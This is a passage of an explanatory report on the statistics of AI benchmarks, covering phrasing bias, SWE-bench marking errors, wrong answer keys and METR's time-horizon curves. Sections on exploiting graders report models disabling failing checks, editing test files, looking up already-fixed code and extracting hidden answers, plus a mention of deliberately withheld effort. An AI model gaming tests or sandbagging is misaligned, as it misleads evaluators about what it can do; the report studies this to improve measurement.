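None of these intervals accounts for how the questions are worded. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, model each result as the system's true accuracy on a question, plus an effect of the particular phrasing, plus luck. The phrasing effects would average out over a long benchmark if they were independent, but the same few people usually write all the questions in a similar style, which may suit one system and not another. Adding more questions in that style does not reduce the bias.

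In a test of seven small open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on eight tasks for which rephrased versions already existed, the score on the original wording differed systematically from the average over the rephrased versions in 38 of the 56 model-task combinations. The differences were as large as 15 points in either direction. Because the direction varied, the models' rankings also changed. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were steadier. Their largest gap was 8 points, for GPT-4.1-mini on a movie-recommendation task.

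To estimate accuracy over phrasings, Jo and Wilson average each question's results over its rephrased versions and then apply a clustered bootstrap, which resamples questions but keeps the versions of each question together. They also propose an adaptive test that needs fewer questions. The reliability of the interval depends on the quality of the rephrasing. Language models wrote some of the new versions, and a version that was accidentally harder or vaguer would make the original question look biased. The models tested are also old by now, and the stronger ones were clearly less sensitive to phrasing.

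### Humanity's First Exam

A more recent benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), combines rephrasing with repeated attempts. It has 544 prompts that should be easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three close variants. Each of 18 models attempted every prompt six times. The main measure is the chance that a model passes all four prompts of a family on four attempts each, which requires 16 passes in a row.

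The five best models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single attempts but passed 80.5% to 92.4% of whole families. Small differences in accuracy on single attempts became larger differences on families. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on families.

Sixteen chances to fail will lower any score, so the size of the drop matters more than its existence. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of passing every prompt, it would pass 16 in a row only 70% of the time. If it instead always passed 97.8% of the prompts and always failed the rest, and the failures were scattered at random over the families, it would pass about 91% of families. The measured figure was 92.4%. Its results on single prompts also fit the second case, since its pass@4 (97.9%) and pass^4 (97.5%) were nearly equal. The best model's results therefore resemble benchmark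 A, in that it is quite consistent and there are a few prompts it consistently fails. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, had a pass@4 of 85.4% and a pass^4 of 60.9%, so luck played a large part in its results. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the lost families were due to prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half to prompts with mixed results.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of underlying capability, because nearly all of them passed at least one attempt in every family. That test is very lenient, since a model that always failed three of the four prompts in a family and always passed the fourth would still meet it. The strongest model's prompt-level results fit better with a small number of consistent weaknesses, many of them in visual perception, than with an intermittent ability.

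Kelly and colleagues follow the advice above when calculating error bars. For most scores, they use a bootstrap that resamples whole families. This gives a margin of 1.5 points for GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score, compared with 1.2 from the simple formula for 544 independent attempts. When a model passed at least once in all 136 families, a bootstrap would return 100% every time, so they use the Wilson interval, which runs from 97.3% to 100%.

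The benchmark includes a prompt only if at least one model from an earlier panel failed it, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models fail on everyday questions. Most of the 18 models came out after the prompts were written, so their own failures did not affect the selection. The human comparison is also incomplete. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, which is below the single-try accuracy of the leading models, but no person was asked to answer the same prompt and its variants 16 times.

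## SWE-bench: when a recorded pass is not a real success

Error bars account for luck and the choice of tasks, but not for passes and fails that were recorded wrongly. In each SWE-bench task, the system receives a problem report from an open-source Python project and the project's code from before the problem was fixed. It writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the automated tests that determine whether the patch passes. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the patch must pass two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the fix, and checks that nothing else broke. Such tests can miss a bug or require a detail that the problem report doesn't mention.

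### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

METR (2026) asked project maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code, to review patches as they would in real life. Two of the four maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, which are three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and nearly all of these patches had passed the tests. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes and did not tell the maintainers which patches were human-written.

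The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had originally accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each AI system's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a system with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. On average, acceptance rates were 34.9 percentage points below test pass rates before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and about 23% were also accepted by a maintainer.

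METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 patches. That figure's Wilson interval runs from 54% to 80%, and the average gap would be about 16 points at 54% and 29 at 80%. The gap also differed by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so some of that difference may come from that reviewer's standards.

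Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more passing patches rejected for not fixing the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models. Whether a rejection makes the recorded pass false depends on the claim it is used to support. A badly styled patch that works is evidence that a system can fix bugs, but not that it writes code that projects would accept.

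METR doesn't conclude that the systems were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their patches after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems.

The grader has a large effect on METR's 50% time horizon, the human completion time at which a system's fitted success probability is 50%. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. The evidence on trends is even weaker. Maintainers' acceptance rates seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only the best models of their time.

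### Correcting for marking errors

Write p for the true success rate, m for the chance that the grader marks a real success as a failure, and f for the chance that it marks a real failure as a pass. Real successes make up a share p of all attempts, and a fraction 1 − m of them pass. Real failures make up the other 1 − p, and a fraction f of them pass too. Adding the two gives:

observed rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

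Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed rate − f)/(1 − m − f)

Suppose a system has a recorded pass rate of 70%, and the tests pass 30% of wrong solutions (f) and fail 5% of correct ones (m). The system's true success rate is (0.70 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 0.40/0.65, or about 62%. Of the 70 recorded passes in every 100 attempts, about 58 are correct solutions and 12 are wrong ones.

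Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimates based on an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. They show that the bias can go either way. The two types of error cancel when the true success rate is f/(f + m), which is 86% in the example. The recorded score is too high below that rate and too low above it. A system that never succeeded would score 30% and a perfect one 95%, so a true difference of 10 points between two systems would become a recorded difference of 6.5.

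More tasks do not help, because they only bring the score closer to the wrong value. With 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval around 70% runs from 61% to 79% and just includes the true rate. With 10,000 tasks, the interval runs from 69% to 71% and excludes the true rate.

A sample of attempts that people have checked by hand does help, because an evaluator can use it to estimate m and f. Those estimates are uncertain too. If people had checked 100 real successes and 100 real failures and found the error rates above, the corrected 62% would have a standard error of 3.4 points even on a benchmark with unlimited tasks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when 1 − m − f is small. With f = 50% and m = 40%, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

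METR's division by 0.68 is the same correction, applied to the maintainers. It assumes that they reject 32% of good patches (m = 32%) and never accept a bad one (f = 0). If we treat the adjusted verdicts as the truth, the study also implies that the tests' error rates are roughly f = 37% and m = 5%. The 5% figure is shaky because it comes from 31 patches that had failed the tests and that METR did not choose at random. These patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch in one of them.

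An evaluator can reuse m and f for another system only if the grader makes the same errors on that system's work. This is doubtful for SWE-bench because GPT-5 and the Claude models differ in code quality.

### Faulty tests and wrong answer keys

Marking errors also concentrate in particular tasks. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests required one particular implementation in 35.5% of the audited tasks and checked for functionality missing from the task description in 18.8%. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails.

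That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any among the tasks OpenAI did not audit. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier put the share at 5% to 10%. METR's single wrongly rejected patch doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's count, because OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, and a system can fail such a task with a patch that is wrong anyway.

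A pass on a flawed task is itself suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning recalled that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter the tests required. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the project's later history in training, stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an automated pipeline had found 27.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks broken and human reviewers had found 34.1% broken. Some had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The best recorded score was 80.3%, which is more than the share of sound tasks, so at least 7.7 percentage points of it must have come from broken tasks by the pipeline's count,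 or 14.4 by the reviewers'.

Question-and-answer benchmarks have the same problem when their answer keys are wrong, and the errors lower the scores of the strongest systems most. A strong system answers an easy question correctly and is marked wrong, while a weak one sometimes gives the key's wrong answer and is marked right. Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally easy questions and the answer key is wrong for two of them. A system that answers everything correctly scores 98%. If the difficulty of every question is set to 0, the Rasch model estimates its ability at 3.9, and any better system gets the same estimate. A model that fits a slope or ceiling for each question can account for the errors in those parameters instead of in the ability estimate.

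In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) use this pattern to search for wrong answer keys. They collected answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks with 20,986 questions, and fitted each question's curve twice, with the ceiling fixed at 100% and then at 0%. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are moving away from the keyed answer. Of the 200 questions with the strongest signal, 95% had wrong keys. Simply counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%. Both figures may be too high, because GPT-5.4 judged each key by weighing the judgments of several strong models, and the search also relies on strong models disagreeing with the key.

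One model in their panel, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78% of the suspect keys, while similar models matched 38%. Developers use this model to score other models' answers. Land and Bikel suggest that it saw the benchmark data in training or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark. As with GPT-5.2's 31 tasks, a pass that should be nearly impossible is evidence about how the system was trained.

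Models can fail easy tasks even when the answer key is correct. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from 15 benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity, and the leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems. But claims about very high reliability require very accurate pass-or-fail labels. METR points out that if label noise capped scores on its benchmark at 98%, every system's 99% time horizon would be zero.

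### Passes gained by exploiting the grader

A system can also pass a task in ways its designers did not intend. In late 2025, CAISI, a US government center that tests AI systems, searched its records for such cases. On five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o4-mini had passed with patches that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. In one of these, it disabled the failing check. On two other tasks, o3 had looked up a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. These cases changed either model's score by at most one point. Several models also edited the test files, but this had no effect because the grader restores those files before marking.

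By mid-2026, false passes could determine an evaluation's result. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's own software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated 50% time horizon depended on how METR counted such attempts.

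| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as passes | over 270 hours | – |

Counting the attempts as failures treats the system as unable to solve those tasks, which may be too harsh, since a system that used a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Leaving them out assumes that the system would have done about as well on them as on similar tasks, and here it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as passes measures the ability to satisfy the grader by any means. METR considers none of the three figures robust. The standard rule seems best for a claim about demonstrated ability, but it can understate what the system can do, which is more dangerous in a safety assessment than overstating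 it.

All three rules depend on catching the cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an automated monitor that found attempts to cheat by every model it checked on cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder, the rates ran from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Many of these attempts may have gained nothing, and the monitor may have missed others. Asking the models was no substitute, since they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI also has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result, and knows of no successful cheating in its published figures. The marking-error formula still applies after such a review, because any exploit the reviewers miss adds to f and any honest solution they reject adds to m.

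### Failures that a better setup would avoid

Recorded failures can also mislead. CORE-Bench tests whether systems can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. The *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* entry on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists the model at 42.2% on the hard version with a scaffold built for the benchmark, and at 33.3% with a general-purpose one. The same model reached 77.8% with Anthropic's own scaffold, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Code* entry, so the 42.2% greatly understated its ability. The leaderboard's team also found grading errors, corrected them by hand, and announced the outcome in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

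A developer's own scaffold doesn't always improve a model's results. When METR (2026) measured time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did no better than METR's default scaffolds. The gain from switching scaffolds seems to depend on how well the existing one suits the model and the tasks.

Pass rates also depend on the evaluator's token limit. Agents often work until they run out of tokens, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Longer tasks need more tokens, roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. On AISI's cybersecurity tests, the best systems had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours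 when limited to 50 million. Newer models gained more from the higher limit, so the limit also affected how fast the field appeared to be improving.

A system that deliberately withheld effort would also score below its ability. For these reasons, evaluators often treat a measured success rate as a lower bound on what a system can do. This is safe only if the recorded passes are real, because a score that includes both false passes and avoidable failures could be above or below the true rate.

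For budgets, at least, an evaluator can check whether the bound is close by raising the limit until the score stops improving. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, AISI found that every model's score leveled off within its usual budget. On the software benchmark TerminalBench, scores were still rising at ten times the budget public evaluations typically report.

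## METR's time horizon: success as a function of task length

A pass rate on SWE-bench describes a system only in relation to SWE-bench's tasks. METR uses a more general unit, the time people need to complete a task. Its 50% time horizon comes from a logistic curve much like the Rasch model's, but METR bases each task's difficulty on human completion times instead of estimating it from the systems' results.

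### The tasks and the human times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, uses a suite of 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are software tasks that take a person a minute or less. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that take about a working day. No task takes a person more than 30 hours. The tasks fall into about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. Each system attempts every task several times, typically eight.

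To time the tasks, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher usually estimates the time. The professionals are new to each project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its current results, compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

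The time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time a task takes people strongly predicts whether an AI system succeeds at it. However, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

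### From the curve to a horizon

METR's model of a system's success probability is:

P(pass) = logistic(slope × (log horizon − log task time))

This is the two-parameter model with log horizon as the ability and log task time as the difficulty. Because the difficulties are fixed in advance, METR can fit each system without results from any other. Each system, rather than each task, has its own slope. The scale also has a natural unit, so doubling the horizon has a clear meaning, unlike doubling the ability in an ordinary item response model. A system with twice the horizon has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people twice as long.

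The formula is simpler in odds:

odds of passing = (horizon/task time)^slope

To find the task length at which a system succeeds with any chosen probability p, set the odds to p/(1 − p) and solve for the task time:

task time = horizon × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/slope)

At p = 50%, the bracket equals 1, so the task time is the 50% horizon. At p = 80%, the bracket equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/4)^(1/slope).

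In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon on METR's list, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its slope was about 0.6, and rounding the horizon to 12 hours gives the following curve.

| Success probability | Task length |
|---|---|
| 99% | 20 seconds |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 80% | 71 minutes |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 40% | 24 hours |
| 20% | 121 hours |

The slope is so shallow that doubling the length of a task from 12 to 24 hours lowers the success rate by only 10 percentage points, but a user who needs 80% reliability is limited to tasks a tenth as long as the headline 50% horizon. The 20% entry lies far outside the data, because no task is longer than 30 hours. METR does not publish 99% horizons, which would need many more very short tasks and would depend heavily on small modeling choices.

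The ranking of two systems can also depend on the chosen success rate. A system with a 50% horizon of 6 hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 90 minutes, which is longer than that of Claude Opus 4.6, even though its 50% horizon is shorter.

A model with a 50% chance of success at its horizon can have a much higher or lower chance on individual tasks of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

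### Weights and error bars

For each system, METR chooses the horizon and slope that maximize a weighted version of the log-likelihood:

sum over tasks of weight × [share passed × log P + share failed × log(1 − P)]

The shares are fractions of the system's attempts at the task. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks has a total weight of 4, while a task alone in its family has a weight of 1. This is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. Dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

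The error bars come from the layered bootstrap mentioned earlier. METR randomly resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task, and refits the curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

These intervals account for the choice of tasks and for chance variation in the attempts, but not for errors in the human times. Including those errors would widen the intervals by 14%, according to ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR also calculates them assuming that the curve has the right shape. The intervals overstate the uncertainty about which of two systems is better, because METR bootstraps each system separately, even though all the systems attempt the same tasks.

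### The regularization error

Until March 3, 2026, METR's software maximized 10 times the log-likelihood minus the square of the slope. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularization, to keep estimates from becoming extreme. Here the penalty pulled every slope toward zero, which made every curve too shallow.

The effect on the horizon depends on how well a system does on the tested tasks. Suppose the data fix a strong system's success rate at 80% on 70-minute tasks. With a slope of 0.7, its 50% horizon is 8.5 hours, and with a slope of 0.6 it is 11.8 hours. For a weak system that passes 20% of 70-minute tasks, the same change in slope lowers the 50% horizon from 9.7 minutes to 6.9. The error had therefore raised the 50% horizons of strong systems and lowered those of weak ones, while it generally lowered 80% horizons for all systems.

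Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. This change is small compared with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the error it corrected was systematic and was largest for the systems that attracted the most attention.

### Why failures on easy tasks flatten the curve

Even after the correction, the logistic curve also predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which AI systems occasionally fail.

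A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 0.7 if the model had predicted a 50% chance of success, but by 6.9 if it had predicted 99.9%. Unexpected failures on short tasks therefore make the fitted slope shallower. For a system with a 12-hour horizon, a slope of 1 implies a 0.14% chance of failing a one-minute task, while a slope of 0.6 implies 1.9%. Because the same slope applies at every task length, a few failures on trivial tasks can change the predictions for tasks hundreds of times longer.

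METR recalculated the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 after changing its record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. A measure of ability should not fall when a system does better. So when a system's 50% horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, it partly reflects how the curve fits failures on easy tasks.

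### Other curves

METR compared the standard fit with about ten alternatives. One kept the logistic shape but gave all systems the same slope. Another multiplied every success probability by 0.995, a ceiling like the one in the four-parameter model, to make failures on easy tasks less improbable. A third kept this ceiling and used the beta-binomial model to let success probabilities vary between tasks of the same length.

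The Cauchy curve replaces the logistic function with 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, which approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly. At x = 5, the logistic curve gives a 0.7% chance of failure and the Cauchy curve gives 6.3%. METR also fitted the logistic and Cauchy curves by least squares, which limits the influence of any one surprising result. The non-parametric methods, such as a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length, assume no particular formula. They use only the results near each length, so they have less data where tasks are scarce.

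For Claude Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. These factors were calculated after undoing an adjustment for noise in the human times, which METR had applied to some of the published results.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on 24-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (standard) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 40% |
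| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 38% |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 36% |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 29% |

Most alternatives lowered the estimated 50% horizons of recent systems, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizons. All the reasonable alternatives gave estimates within METR's published intervals.

To see which curve predicts best, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and compared its predictions with the results on the missing family. The logistic curve with a common slope had the smallest error on both measures. Estimating a separate slope for each system apparently adds more noise than information. Several other methods, including the Weibull curve and the standard fit, did about equally well.

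This result favors the lower estimate of about 8 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 over the published 12. It is not decisive, because the test averages over all systems and task lengths, so a common slope could be the best choice overall and still be wrong for the strongest system. The predictions would have been better if the original penalty had shrunk slopes toward their average instead of toward zero.

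### A constant chance of failure per minute

All these curves describe the data without explaining why longer tasks are harder. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed an explanation in 2025, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose a system has the same small chance of making a fatal error in each minute of a task, as measured in human working time. To succeed, it has to get through every minute. Its success probability then halves each time the task grows by one horizon, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

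P(pass) = 2^(−task time/horizon)

This model has no slope to estimate, so the 50% horizon determines the predicted success rate at every task length. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. A system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours should succeed on 80% of 3.9-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 does not fit those predictions. Its 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon. Gus Hamilton answered with a more general curve from survival analysis, the Weibull curve, which METR included in its comparison:

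P(pass) = 2^(−(task time/horizon)^k)

If k is 1, the Weibull model is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the chance of failure per extra minute falls as tasks get longer. The Weibull values in the table imply a k of about 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, so its failure rate four hours into a task is about half its rate after one hour.

One reading is that a system that has survived the early stages of a task has probably understood it and can recover from later mistakes. But a mixture of tasks would produce the same pattern even if Ord were right about each one. Suppose every task has its own constant failure rate, and the rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of one per horizon. Averaging over the tasks gives:

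P(pass) = 1/(1 + task time/horizon)

This is exactly METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1. As with the power laws from repeated attempts, the average success rate falls slowly because tasks differ in how often errors occur, and the successes at great lengths come from tasks where errors are rare. Pass-or-fail results on tasks of different lengths therefore cannot establish that a system becomes more reliable as it works through a task. Records of when each run went wrong within a task would be better evidence.

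### How few tasks decide the result

In 2025, the leading systems' horizons were mostly between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a late-2025 post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of the HCAST tasks are public, and many in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, which AI developers train for anyway. A developer could lengthen a system's horizon by training on similar problems, without meaning to affect METR's results.

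In the post's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed every task between two and four hours long, which lowered the curve. That range had six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post speculates that Anthropic had avoided training on such contests for safety reasons. If so, the estimate reflected both a weakness in cybersecurity and a limit on task length.

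The post's author also questions whether the horizon adds anything to a plain percentage. He or she assumed a fixed slope of 0.7, calculated horizons from each system's overall score alone, and got much the same upward trend. A commenter noted that the conversion greatly magnifies small differences in score. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and o3 had overall scores of roughly 75%, 70% and 66%, and horizons of 289, 138 and 94 minutes, so a lead of about five points over GPT-5 gave Claude Opus 4.5 about twice the horizon.

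A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the logistic curve was not responsible for the exponential trend, because even a crude straight-line fit gives one. The employee attributed the trend to task lengths being spread evenly on a logarithmic scale while raw scores rose roughly linearly. This answers the objection about the logistic function, but it also confirms that the trend depends on which tasks are in the suite. Another commenter, who co-wrote METR's original paper, disagreed with some of the post but listed the limited number and range of tasks among the main reasons people overrate the horizon.

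METR later checked whether published tasks had inflated the results. For most systems, excluding the 34 public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it cut the horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, where the system passed several tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had usually failed. On one of them, the pass rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the system had memorized them.

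METR interprets the result to mean that a few tasks can have a large effect on a horizon, which supports the post's main complaint. The check also only partly tested the worry about training, because it could detect training on the public tasks but not a general advantage on the kinds of problems that developers and METR both favor.

Revising the suite had a similar effect. Time Horizon 1.1 added 73 tasks to the original 170, dropped 15 and changed 53 others. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the changed tasks and to random variation between runs. The new estimates generally stayed within the old intervals, partly because those intervals were wide.

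### Saturation of the suite

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people at least 8 hours, up from 14. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. However, METR had human completion times for only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

Even 31 tasks are too few to measure a horizon of 12 hours or more. Suppose they all took 8 hours. With a slope of 0.6, a system with a 12-hour horizon would pass 56% of them, and one with a 24-hour horizon would pass 66%. If each system always passes or always fails a given task, the standard error of either percentage is about 9 points, and more if tasks in the same family tend to be passed or failed together. Using results on shorter tasks to improve the estimate relies on the assumed shape of the curve.

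The problem is worse for the upper limit of the interval than for the lower. Passes on 8-hour tasks are evidence against a short horizon, but only failures on long tasks are evidence against a very long one. When a system passes most of the tasks in the suite, the likelihood hardly changes as the horizon rises, so the upper limit becomes very large.

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. An estimate in this range is better evidence that a system is beyond what the tasks can measure reliably than of how far beyond it is.

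### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with a new set of tasks, TH2, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The paper also introduced a capability index, the MCI, with its own modeling method.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are again estimates. This is hard to avoid because timing even a few people on a week-long task is slow and expensive, but it means that a week-long horizon depends largely on how long researchers think the work would take.

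Progress was weaker on tasks that require judgment and have no automatic grader. In one, systems had to design AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff scored the designs and found none good enough to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, adds that the systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had also used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in September, in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

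Tasks like these fit poorly into a model of passes against task length. A person can score an argument quickly, so the task might count as easy by human time, but systems still do it less well than people. Pass-or-fail marking can also hide improvement. A year earlier, every system's evaluation designs were "clearly below the bar", and by November, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar". If a pass meant a design that METR would use, the success rate would have been zero both times. There are also only a few judgment tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly systems will improve on them.

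OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on the automatically graded tasks in METR's original suite. The writer and investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate this gap. According to Faisal, Naam put the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, while figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. Those ratios compare different tasks that were graded differently, so they don't directly measure METR's error. They do suggest that a horizon measured on well-specified, automatically graded tasks is a poor guide to how long a task an employee can safely hand over to a model.

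## Reanalyses of METR's data that let equally long tasks differ in difficulty

METR's curve predicts a system's chance of success only from how long a task takes people, so it gives the same chance for all tasks of equal length. In METR's results, however, GPT-5 always passed some tasks near its horizon and always failed others. Several people have since refitted METR's data with models in which two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. Some models add a random difference between tasks, some let difficulty rise unevenly with human time, and some allow for errors in the human times.

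### A random term for each task

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on LessWrong, keeps METR's link between difficulty and human time but adds a term for everything else about the task:

difficulty = intercept + rate × log human time + random term

The random terms follow a bell curve centered on zero, and the model estimates the curve's width along with the systems' abilities. A task's results across all systems determine its term, so if systems that usually fail four-hour tasks keep passing one of them, that task's term is negative. The probability of success then follows the two-parameter model, with a slope for each task, whereas METR's model has a slope for each system. The fit is Bayesian, so a prior keeps the terms of tasks with little data close to zero.

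Moss converts the random term into time by asking how long an average task of the same difficulty would be. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is more than 20, so an unusually hard 10-minute task can be as difficult for AI as an average three-hour task.

### Typical and marginal horizons

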